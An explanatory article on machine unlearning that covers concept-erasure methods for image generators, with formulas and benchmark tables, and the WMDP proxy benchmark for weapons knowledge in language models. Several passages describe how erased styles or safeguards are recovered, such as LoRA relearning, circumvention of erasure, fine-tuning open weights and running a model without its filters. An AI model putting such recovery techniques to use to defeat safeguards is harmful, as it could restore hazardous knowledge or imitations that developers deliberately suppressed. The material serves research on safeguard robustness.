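# Removing an artist's style and removing hazardous knowledge from trained AI models

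## Two kinds of removal request and the terms they need

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing an AI model after training so that it no longer shows the effect of chosen data or knowledge. The field developed in response to privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and researchers wondered whether a company could comply without scrapping every model trained on that data. With image generators and chatbots, people now also want to remove things that are much harder to define than one person's records, including an artist's style and the knowledge that would help somebody build a biological weapon. The thing to be removed is called the target. For image generators, the target is usually something a prompt can name, such as an artist or a celebrity, and researchers call this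 kind of unlearning concept erasure.

Greg Rutkowski paints fantasy scenes, and by 2022 his name appeared in more image prompts than Picasso's or Leonardo's. Harrison Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* describes what happened when Rutkowski objected. That autumn he and other artists asked Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, to remove their work from its models. In November the company released a new version in which Rutkowski's name no longer produced his style. The next year a user called Lykon trained a small add-on to restore his style and posted it on CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, with the comment "This isn't perfect but it's close enough." Lykon promised to take it down if Rutkowski asked.

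The people most likely to undo an artist's removal, then, are hobbyists who like the pictures. Each failure adds one more imitation, and most of the harm to the artist comes as imitations accumulate. Rutkowski, for example, feared that he would no longer be able to find his own work online. Some imitations are harmful on their own. May (2026), in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, reported that ChatGPT had been signing imitation New Yorker cartoons with the names of real cartoonists, which credits living people with drawings they never made. Such complaints continue. In November 2026, Axel Scheffler, the illustrator of *The Gruffalo*, was "seriously considering" legal action over AI pictures of the character, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is threatening legal action against AI companies*.

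The request to remove weapons knowledge usually comes from the developer, or from a government pressing the developer, who want a language model that cannot help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) quotes an American executive order, since rescinded, that described the danger as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts are also a concern. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Such people can have the training, money and patience to recover the target, and one success could kill a great many people. A safeguard that fails against one determined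 group in fifty is therefore inadequate, even though an eraser that lets through one imitation in fifty still helps an artist.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image diffusion model. Its training starts by spoiling pictures. An encoder compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, $z_0$, and the training program mixes random noise into that array, a little at the first step and so much by the last that almost nothing of the picture remains. The network receives a noisy version $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the image's caption, and has to predict the noise that went in. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to keep the error small:

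$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(c)) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction, and $\tau(c)$ is the text embedding of the caption $c$. The embedding is a set of vectors that a separate network, the text encoder, computes from the words. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) and other papers on concept erasure build on this set-up because most erasure methods try to change the noise prediction.

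To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. It starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts. A decoder then turns the cleaned array into an image. The text embedding goes into the network at every step, so the prompt influences the picture from the first rough shapes to the last details.

One more device strengthens the prompt. At each step the program computes two predictions, $\epsilon_c$ with the prompt and $\epsilon_u$ without it, and exaggerates the difference. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) gives the formula for this, which goes by the name of classifier-free guidance:

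$$\epsilon_{\text{cfg}} = \epsilon_u + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

With $s = 1$, the prompt has its ordinary influence. With $s = 7$, a difference of 0.1 between the two predictions at any point becomes 0.7. For this kind of model, "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" is therefore a direction, meaning the difference those words make to the predicted noise at each step.

An artist's name can stop working in prompts because the text encoder no longer gives it a distinctive embedding, or because the denoising network no longer responds to that embedding with the artist's lighting and brushwork. The first seems to have happened to Rutkowski's name in 2022. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that the company had not filtered out the artists and that the change came from how the tool encodes data, as Fortune (2022) reported. According to The Decoder, the new version replaced CLIP,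 OpenAI's model for matching text with images, with an open substitute from the research group LAION, which changed the embeddings. Harrison Dupré presents the new version as a response to Rutkowski's concerns, while Mostaque's account is that nobody restricted the names on purpose. Rutkowski had asked for his work to be removed from the model, but in both accounts his pictures stayed in the training data and what changed was the result of typing his name.

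### Weights, activations and who holds them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, then gives a score to every token that could come next. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every user. The layers use these weights to compute new vectors, called activations, for each prompt. Given "The capital of France is", the activations lead to a high score for "Paris". That fact depends on many weights in combination rather than a single entry, and the same weights also contribute to many other predictions.

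A developer can therefore intervene at several points. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, distinguishes methods that change the weights from methods that act on the prompt, the activations or the final scores.

Fine-tuning is further training. Someone takes a finished model and runs more examples through it, usually far fewer than the original training used, adjusting the weights in the same way as before. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of it. It leaves an original weight matrix $W$ untouched, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

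$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. If the thin matrices are eight numbers wide, they have 65,536 entries between them, or 0.4% as many. They fit in a small file that people can share separately from the model, and Lykon's Rutkowski add-on was one such file.

Developers use fine-tuning to make a model stop producing a target, and others use it to bring the target back. Recovery is any way of getting a model to produce the target after unlearning. Relearning is recovery by further training, whether on the target or on something else.

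Whether an outsider can try relearning depends on who holds the weights. When a company runs a model on its own computers and sells access, users send prompts and receive answers. The company can screen both, change the model overnight, and close an account, which is how Anthropic could block the scientists it was worried about. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and retrain, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a model has no guardrails beyond what is in the weights, because filters on prompts and outputs belong to the software around it, and whoever downloads the model decides whether to use any. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that fine-tuning can often easily undo protections that a developer added after training, though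 the effort needed varies and is not always clear in advance.

Stable Diffusion had open weights, so nobody needed Stability AI's permission to restore Rutkowski's style to it. A developer releasing an open-weight language model has to assume that somebody will try to restore weapons knowledge that was removed. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company assessed the risk of releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning it, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

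### Why there is no row to delete

Deleting a row from a database removes the record, but a trained model has no separate record for each training example. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the error on a few examples, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so a painting used early in training affects every later step, and no one can simply subtract its contribution afterwards. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, describe every parameter as causally entangled with every training sample. They conclude that completely removing one sample's influence from a conventionally trained model requires training a new model from scratch.

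A fact also has no clear boundaries. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask what it would mean to forget that Paris is the capital of France. Should the model also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France? A request to "forget Stephen King" is similarly unclear, because it might cover the author's life, the novels, quotations from them, or the film adaptations.

The training data, unlike the model, is something a developer can treat as a database. So there is one sure procedure: take the unwanted items out of the data and train again. Researchers call this the gold standard, and Yoon and colleagues write out what it asks of any shortcut. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $F$ is the part whose effect should go, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is everything else. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs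 on the same data give two different models, and a fair comparison has to cover all the models that a procedure might produce. Write $\Theta_R$ for a model trained from scratch on the retain set, $\Theta'$ for the model that comes out of unlearning, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the distribution of each. Unlearning is exact if

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

and approximate, within a tolerance $\tau$, if

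$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

The distance may compare weights or behaviour over some set of prompts. Either way, the comparison is with a model never trained on the target's data. A model that refuses every question about the target can fail this test, because the comparison model would sometimes guess, and sometimes guess correctly.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for work that aims at this standard. But many researchers use it for any method that makes a model stop producing something, and by "retain set" they often mean just a sample of examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

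Retraining, the gold standard, discards all the computation that went into the old model, and a company with a thousand requests might have to do it many times. Dai and Gifford studied how a model would differ if any single image had been missing from its training set. Testing this by brute force took 1,282 separate models, even for sets of only 256 and 1,024 small pictures of handwritten digits. For larger sets, they built a model out of many components, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged the components' predictions. To remove an artist, they switched off every component that had seen the artist's work. The remaining model is as free of the artist as a retrained one would be, and the number of components needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of artists. But a developer has to choose this design before training starts because, as Bogen and colleagues observe,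 an existing model can't be converted to it.

Even with unlimited computing, someone has to decide what belongs in the forget set. For an artist, the obvious candidate is a list of works, plus any copies and imitations a search can find. There is no such list for weapons knowledge. Yoon and colleagues criticize WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge, because lower scores on it, though they show that a capability has shrunk, don't correspond to any particular set of deleted documents.

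### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion about unlearning to the term's use for two different aims, removal and suppression. Removal means that the target, or the data behind it, no longer influences the model's weights. Suppression means that the target no longer appears in the model's outputs, whether or not the weights still encode it. Most unlearning methods for generative models suppress the target, some by further training or directly editing the model and others by putting a filter around the unchanged model.

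They warn that suppression does not replace removal. Suppressed information may still be in the weights, where it can influence other outputs or come out under an unusual prompt. A filter can even require keeping the target. To block pictures of Spiderman, for example, a system needs a component that recognises him, and that component probably had to learn from pictures of him.

How much the difference between suppression and removal matters depends on the reason for the request. An artist who objects to the use of their paintings without consent still has that objection after a developer suppresses the style. An artist who objects only to the flood of imitations may be satisfied with suppression. Which of these objections the law recognises, for a style or for a face, is a separate question. A safety team wants hazardous knowledge removed only because an attacker can recover suppressed knowledge,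 and has a harder time recovering knowledge that is no longer in the weights.

Removal does not guarantee suppression either. If a developer deletes every document containing a certain phone number and retrains, the new model may still produce that number, because it was trained on many others. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman still leaves pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween. Bogen and colleagues found that an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures could still produce something close to Mickey Mouse. A broader forget set would help, but to reliably keep a model from producing Spiderman, it might have to include comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Losing things the developer meant to keep is called collateral damage, and it tends to grow with the forget set.

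Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest that removing one artist's works from a large training set can change a model's output very little. They first generated a picture with a model trained on 1,336 artworks. Its nearest match in the data was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model produced a clearly different picture. They then repeated the test with a model trained on 50,000 artworks. The nearest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and the picture hardly changed without his works. They conjecture that other works in a big collection carry the same features. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that a model trained without any David Hockney might in principle still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* from parodies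 and glimpses of it elsewhere in the data, though Dai called such scenarios speculative.

This does not fully settle what would happen with Rutkowski, because Dai and Gifford ran their text-prompt tests on photographs of celebrities and did not check whether a painter's name still produced the painter's style. A name that appears in captions next to one person's paintings, and hardly anywhere else, should lose much of its effect when those paintings are removed. There is also some evidence that a whole style affects a model more than a random batch of pictures does. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) compares models retrained without one style with models retrained without the same number of randomly chosen images. Leaving out the style changed the noise predictions for pictures in that style more than the random deletion did. Noise predictions are internal to the model, so this result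 does not show whether a viewer would notice the difference in a finished picture.

The redundancy is worse with hazardous knowledge, because the dangerous part may never have been stated in the data. A developer can leave out a specific item, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But Bogen and colleagues note that the formulas for some toxic molecules follow from high-school chemistry, so a model could work them out without having seen them. To prevent this through removal, a developer would have to remove high-school chemistry as well.

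## How a style or a likeness is erased from an image generator

Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Because retraining takes so much computing, researchers have tried since 2023 to edit the finished model instead. With any method, they have to decide what the model should draw when somebody types the erased name, and most of the differences between the methods come from that decision.

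### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs no pictures by the artist, only the name. It starts from the idea that any picture the original model associates with the artist should become rarer:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the original model, $\theta$ is the edited one, $x$ is a picture and $c$ is the artist's name. The term $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the name fits the picture, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. If the original model would produce two pictures equally often, and the name fits the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1, then with $\eta = 1$ the edited model should produce the first an eighth as often as the second.

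A diffusion model doesn't compute these probabilities, so the formula needs translating into noise predictions. Bayes' rule gives $P(c \mid x) = P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to the picture, removes $P(c)$, which is the same for every picture:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

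Each gradient is the direction in which to change a picture to make it more probable. A diffusion model's noise prediction is the same direction apart from a scaling factor, and since the factor is the same in every term, noise predictions can replace the gradients:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon_u - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

On the right side of the equation, $\epsilon_c$ is the original model's prediction with the artist's name as the prompt, and $\epsilon_u$ is its prediction with no prompt. The result is what the edited model should predict when given the name.

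Suppose that at some point in the picture the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the name, so the name adds 0.3. With $\eta = 1$ the new target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$, so the name now subtracts 0.3. The same reversal applies across the whole picture and at every step of denoising. If the name used to produce swirling brushwork and strong yellows, it now steers the picture away from them, while the words for the subject still have their usual effect.

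So ESD reverses the name's effect instead of only removing it. Setting $\eta = 0$ would only remove it, by making the prediction with the name equal the prediction without a prompt. *All but One* (2023) describes a later variant, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, that aims at roughly this. Classifier-free guidance then amplifies ESD's reversal. At a guidance scale of 7, the original model would have used $0.2 + 7 \times 0.3 = 2.3$, while the edited one uses $0.2 - 7 \times 0.3 = -1.9$, assuming its prediction without a prompt is still 0.2.

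To train the model towards this target, the program keeps a frozen copy of the original and edits a second copy. The edited copy partly denoises a picture prompted by the artist's name, and the frozen copy then makes its two predictions for that picture. The program combines the two predictions by the formula and adjusts the edited copy's weights to shrink the squared difference between the edited copy's prediction and the result. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each concept they erased. *CRCE* (2025) points out that the procedure doesn't refer to any concept except the erased one, so nothing protects related concepts.

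A larger $\eta$ makes this worse. In tests on nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising $\eta$ to 10 removed 92% of cases and lowered accuracy by 34%.

To test how well styles could be erased, Gandikota and colleagues erased those of Thomas Kinkade, Kelly McKernan, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, one at a time. They showed thirteen participants five real works by an artist and one other picture, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Real works by the artist scored 3.85 on average. The unedited model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly more than the 3.16 for real works by another, similar artist. After ESD, the imitations scored 1.12. Listing the artist's name as something to avoid, which performs a similar subtraction during image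 generation without changing the weights, lowered the score only to 2.22.

The panel had only thirteen people, but the drop was large enough to show that typing the artist's name no longer produced the style. Gandikota and colleagues also described the edited weights as safe to distribute. Within months, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) undercut that claim by recovering erased styles.

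### Where the name enters the picture

Stable Diffusion's denoising network receives the prompt only through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, two matrices, $W^K$ and $W^V$, turn every token's embedding into a key and a value. The layer compares the query at each position in the picture with all the keys, then gives that position a mixture of the values, with the largest share from the tokens whose keys match best.

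One version of ESD, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention weights, and the other, ESD-u, trains only the remaining weights. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, pictures in other artists' styles also lost some of their Van Gogh-like features. ESD-x removed his style mainly when the prompt contained his name, and it hardly changed the pictures in other styles. They recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

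ESD-x spares other painters' styles because it changes how the model connects an artist's name to the style. The drawback for the artist is that it leaves alone the weights that contribute to a visual concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, ESD-x is closer to suppression than to removal, even though its changes to the weights are permanent.

### Giving the name a new meaning

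In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replace the target with a broader concept, called an anchor, which the user names. "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat", and "Van Gogh painting" becomes "painting". A request for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh should then produce an ordinary painting of olive trees.

Formally, they minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between what the model draws for the anchor and what it draws for the target. In practice this again comes down to matching noise predictions:

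$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(c_a)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(c_e)) \rVert\,\big]$$

Here $c_a$ is the anchor prompt, $c_e$ is the target prompt and $w_t$ is a weight for each denoising step. The program holds the anchor's prediction fixed and changes only the target's. If the model predicts 0.3 for "painting" and 0.5 for "Van Gogh painting" at the same point, the prediction for "Van Gogh painting" is trained toward 0.3, whereas ESD would train it toward −0.1.

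For each style, Kumari and colleagues collected 200 prompts about paintings, had the model generate 1,000 pictures from them, and then added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh" to the prompts. In a second version, they paired the altered prompts with the ordinary paintings and trained the model normally, as if the prompts described the paintings accurately. The model learned more slowly with this version, which also did more damage to neighbouring concepts. Training the model to make larger errors on the target was worse still, and gradually turned its pictures into noise.

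Their method took about five minutes per target. One of the four styles they erased was Greg Rutkowski's, so within months of his complaint there was a working way to do what he had asked, at least for his name. They also compared editing different parts of the model. When they edited only the text embedding of the name, a user could get around the change by accident, since typing "Van Gough" still produced Van Gogh's style. Editing the cross-attention weights also worked for the misspelling.

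The anchor has its own side effects. *All but One* found that ESD tends to send the erased name to something completely unrelated, whereas Kumari and colleagues' method also affects nearby concepts. Someone also has to choose the anchor, and the choice is less obvious for a well-known face than for Van Gogh, who can be replaced with "painting".

### Solving for the weights

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, which Gandikota and other colleagues published in 2024, does without gradual training. It keeps the anchor but applies it inside the cross-attention layers, where each matrix multiplies text embeddings and nothing else. For every such matrix $W$, it looks for a new matrix $W'$ that treats the target's embedding as $W$ treated the anchor's, and leaves a list of protected concepts as they were. *A Concept is More Than a Word* gives the objective behind edits of this kind:

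$$\min_{W'} \sum_{e \in E} \lVert W'\tau(c_e) - W\tau(c_a) \rVert^2 + \sum_{p \in P} \lVert W'\tau(c_p) - W\tau(c_p) \rVert^2$$

$E$ is the set of targets and $P$ the set of protected concepts. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one calculation:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{e} W\tau(c_a)\tau(c_e)^\top + \sum_{p} W\tau(c_p)\tau(c_p)^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{e} \tau(c_e)\tau(c_e)^\top + \sum_{p} \tau(c_p)\tau(c_p)^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

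The inverse exists only if the targets and protected concepts between them cover every dimension of the embedding.

Erasing one artist can also change the output for similar artists who are not on the protected list. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and $W$ were the single row $(2, 3)$. Let "painting" be $(1, 0)$ and "Van Gogh painting" be $(1, 1)$, so that $W$ maps them to 2 and 5. With "painting" as both the anchor and the only protected concept, the formula gives $W' = (2, 0)$, which maps both to 2. But another artist at $(1, 0.8)$, who was not on the protected list, also goes from 4.4 to 2. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes it easier to separate artists, but editing one name still tends to change the output for names with similar embeddings.

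Two other methods from 2024 addressed how to erase many concepts at once and how to choose which weights to change. MACE (mass concept erasure) erased 100 concepts by training a separate module for each, then merging the modules into a single update with a closed-form calculation (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *HyperErase*). SalUn (saliency unlearning) uses gradients to measure how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the forget set, then updates only the weights that score above a threshold.

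Newer papers try to outperform all of these methods. ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts and MACE are still standard baselines, and ESD also serves as the teacher for a newer method. SalUn is now less prominent than the others. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) mentions it among earlier methods but leaves it out of the main comparison. That comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the paper calls the standard base model for this research, although it dates from 2022.

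### A style and a face

A style affects the whole picture, including its colours, brushwork and light, while the other words in the prompt determine the subject. A face takes up a small part of the picture but must remain the same person in any pose, costume or setting. George and colleagues' results suggest that this difference affects erasure. They used a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures from each edited model. The character group was Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi, Mickey Mouse and Pikachu, and the style group was Van Gogh, Monet and cartoon style.

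| Method | Characters erased | Related characters kept | Styles erased | Related styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 98% | 23% | 70% | 71% |
| UCE | 92% | 57% | 29% | 93% |
| Ablating Concepts | 97% | 59% | 86% | 72% |
| MACE | 99% | 17% | 100% | 3% |
| TILDE | 99% | 64% | 88% | 76% |

With every method except MACE, characters were easier to erase than styles, but erasing them did more damage to similar concepts. A likely reason is that names of people all produce much the same thing, a human figure with a face, so changing how the model responds to one name also affects others. A style is less sharply defined, and a picture can keep some of Monet's style after losing the rest. However, the groups are small, and half of the characters are cartoons.

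MACE's score on styles shows why the "erased" columns can mislead when read alone. In that test, MACE also kept only 1% of unrelated concepts, so the model had more or less stopped working. The damage was less severe in some other tests, so this result may be due as much to the settings as to the method.

TILDE is George and colleagues' own method, and it takes a third position on what the name should produce. It has no anchor. For a prompt $y$, the edited model should draw what the old one would have drawn, except that pictures showing the target become rarer:

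$$p_{\text{new}}(x \mid y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x \mid y)\, e^{-E(x)}$$

This resembles the formula from which ESD starts, but the penalty $E(x)$ is zero unless the CLIP similarity between the picture and a description of the target exceeds a threshold. When George and colleagues erased Pikachu, the model kept 76% of related characters with the threshold and only 8% without it.

A person's likeness also has to be erased across many contexts. *A Concept is More Than a Word* argues that a name alone describes a person too narrowly, because users will ask for that person waving, shaking hands or standing beside somebody else. Its remedy for ESD and similar methods is to train on pairs of prompts such as "Henry Cavill waving" and "a man waving". The two prompts differ only in the person, so the training is less likely to disturb anything else.

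In the test, ten celebrities were erased at once, and the model then generated 2,000 pictures, from plain portraits to crowded scenes. A vision-language model scored how much each picture resembled the real person, from 0 to 100. When ESD was trained with varied prompts instead of bare names, the average score for the erased celebrities fell from 11.8 to 5.5, while the score for fifteen others the model was supposed to keep rose from 31.7 to 46.2. Training on prompts with too much context erased less because the scenery crowded out the face, as in one prompt with Cavill jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt.

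UCE needed a different remedy because its calculation works on the embedding. The embedding of "Henry Cavill waving" includes the waving, so the edit would stop the model from showing anyone waving. The solution was to blend 0.1% of a phrase like "a man" into the embedding of the name. This lowered the erased celebrities' score from 4.5 to 2.8, but the other celebrities' score also fell, from 31.4 to 24.4.

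### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, use flow matching instead of the older kind of diffusion. Training mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity, $x_1 - x_0$, which is the direction from the picture to the noise. The program generates a picture by starting from noise and following the predicted velocity backwards. The network processes text tokens and image patches together in joint attention layers, so it lacks the separate cross-attention layers that bring the prompt into older models and that ESD-x and UCE edit.

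The older methods had mixed results on these models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), which deals with offensive text inside generated images, reports that ESD-x could not erase effectively on Stable Diffusion 3. On FLUX, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, list an ESD result that reduced the number of nude body parts detected only from 605 to 506. Sun and colleagues, in the *HyperErase* paper, reduced the number from 710 to 286 on FLUX with ESD-u. The choice of which weights to change may matter more in these models because they have no separate cross-attention layers for the prompt, but none of these tests compares ESD-x and ESD-u directly.

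Differential Vector Erasure, or DVE, leaves the weights alone and corrects the velocity while the picture forms. It flips the sign so that the velocity $v$ points from noise to picture. At each step the model computes a velocity for the user's prompt, one for the target ("a painting by Van Gogh") and one for the anchor ("a painting"). The direction from target to anchor is $\Delta v = v_{\text{anchor}} - v_{\text{target}}$. DVE then measures how far the user's velocity points along it:

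$$s = v_{\text{user}} \cdot \frac{\Delta v}{\lVert \Delta v \rVert}$$

A strongly negative $s$ means that the picture is heading for Van Gogh. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\kappa$, DVE adds a correction:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{user}} + \gamma(\kappa - s)\frac{\Delta v}{\lVert \Delta v \rVert}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\kappa = -15$ and $\gamma = 3$. A picture with $s = -10$ is left unchanged, while one with $s = -20$ gets a push of $3 \times 5 = 15$, which raises $s$ to $-5$. Because the correction depends on what the picture is becoming rather than on the words in the prompt, it also works when a user uploads an existing picture for FLUX to edit. The extra predictions increase the time per picture from about 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first eight of 28 steps reduces it to 8.6 seconds.

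ActErase works at generation time too, but on activations. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, run the model on a prompt with the target and on one without, and compare the activations in its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after the attention layers have mixed in information from elsewhere. They mark the places where the target produces the stronger response. When a user later asks for the target, the program overwrites the marked activations with averages from the harmless prompts:

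$$x_{\text{new}} = M \odot x_{\text{avg}} + (1 - M) \odot x_{\text{target}}$$

$M$ is 1 at the marked places and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In a test on nudity, the detector found 6 body parts after this replacement, down from 665. The same replacement in the cross-attention layers left 206, which suggests that the layers that bring in the prompt are not the only good place to intervene.

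Both methods are effectively filters, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. That is a step back from what Gandikota and colleagues were trying to do in 2023.

The papers on HyperErase, ActErase and DVE all tested style erasure on Van Gogh, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci. A classifier predicted the artist of each picture. The table gives the share of pictures for which the erased artist was the top prediction, then, after the slash, the share for which the artist was among the top five.

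| Base model | Method | Van Gogh | Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 74% / 100% | 20% / 100% |
| | ESD | 22% / 52% | 4% / 76% |
| | HyperErase | 16% / 48% | 8% / 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 80% / 96% | 20% / 100% |
| | ESD | 36% / 78% | 0% / 56% |
| | UCE | 2% / 30% | 2% / 56% |
| | ActErase | 0% / 10% | 0% / 30% |
| FLUX | none | 0% / 22% | 0% / 42% |
| | ESD | 0% / 8% | 0% / 44% |
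| | DVE | 0% / 10% | 0% / 28% |

ActErase has the clearest success here, with a large drop from a high starting point. The FLUX rows are much weaker evidence because the classifier never made Van Gogh its first guess, even for the unedited model. Either FLUX imitates him poorly or the classifier fails to recognise its imitations, so DVE had little to erase. The 2% for UCE also seems inconsistent with George and colleagues' finding that UCE erased only 29% of styles, but they used a different judge, asked it a different question, and included cartoon style in the average.

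### Many requests, one after another

A company that honours takedown requests will receive them over months and years, but most erasure methods work poorly when targets are removed one after another. Sun and colleagues applied ESD to 14 targets in sequence, ending with Van Gogh. This erased Van Gogh, but also nearly everything else. The model's FID, which measures how far its pictures are from real ones, rose from 17.8 to 155.8. Applying ESD to all 14 targets at once did less damage, with an FID of 22.6.

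HyperErase generates a weight change for each prompt instead of putting every erasure into the same weights. Sun and colleagues first use ESD-u to make LoRA add-ons for each target separately, saving 50 versions of each. They then train a second network, a hypernetwork, to take a prompt and generate a suitable add-on. If someone asks for a Van Gogh, the add-on erases Van Gogh. If the prompt is unrelated to every target, the add-on should change almost nothing. With all 14 targets trained together, HyperErase did about as well as a separate ESD model for each target and kept picture quality at the level of the unedited model.

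The hypernetwork does not handle requests that arrive one at a time. When it learned the targets in sequence, starting with Van Gogh, the classifier attributed 84% of pictures to him, compared with 74% for the unedited model. Training on the 13 later targets had overwritten the first. A company would have to retrain the hypernetwork on the full list whenever a new artist came forward, or at least revisit the old names while training on the new one.

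### Living artists

Van Gogh and Picasso are convenient test cases because a classifier can recognise their styles, but neither artist is alive to request removal. They are also very famous, and the model has probably seen their work under many captions besides their names. There is less evidence on living artists. It includes the 2023 user study and Kumari and colleagues' Rutkowski test. *A Concept is More Than a Word* also erased Kelly McKernan's style from Stable Diffusion with five methods, including ESD and UCE, and then repeated each erasure with varied prompts such as "a work of art of a fox in the style of Kelly McKernan".

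Each model generated 1,000 images in McKernan's style and images for 960 prompts covering 24 other artists. The varied prompts preserved the other artists' styles better with four of the methods and made no clear difference with UCE. Erasure of McKernan's style improved with two methods, stayed about the same with ESD, and got worse with the other two, so some of the protection for other artists came with weaker erasure of McKernan's style.

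## How hazardous knowledge is unlearned from a language model, and which methods serve both

A researcher can test whether an image generator can still imitate an artist by typing the artist's name and looking at the pictures. Testing a language model for weapons knowledge requires dangerous questions with correct answers, and publishing those would help attackers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by asking about knowledge closely related to the dangerous knowledge. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions (1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry) and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

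### Questions that stand near the hazard

The academics and consultants who wrote WMDP's questions first worked out how an attacker would proceed. In biology, for example, an attacker would choose a pathogen, find its blueprint, build it and test it. The writers then identified what the attacker would need to know at each stage. They also sorted knowledge by how hazardous it is, from facts any model should know, such as that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, to information no model should give out, such as a recipe for smallpox. WMDP's questions come from the expert knowledge between these extremes, such as reverse genetics, the techniques for reconstructing viruses.

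Some questions cover work that an attacker would have to understand first, such as research on making known pathogens more dangerous, which is a step towards designing new ones. In chemistry, topics such as synthesis include both harmless and very dangerous questions, so the writers stayed near the boundary between the two. For cyberweapons, they asked about components such as the payload and the trigger, and favoured those mainly useful for attack.

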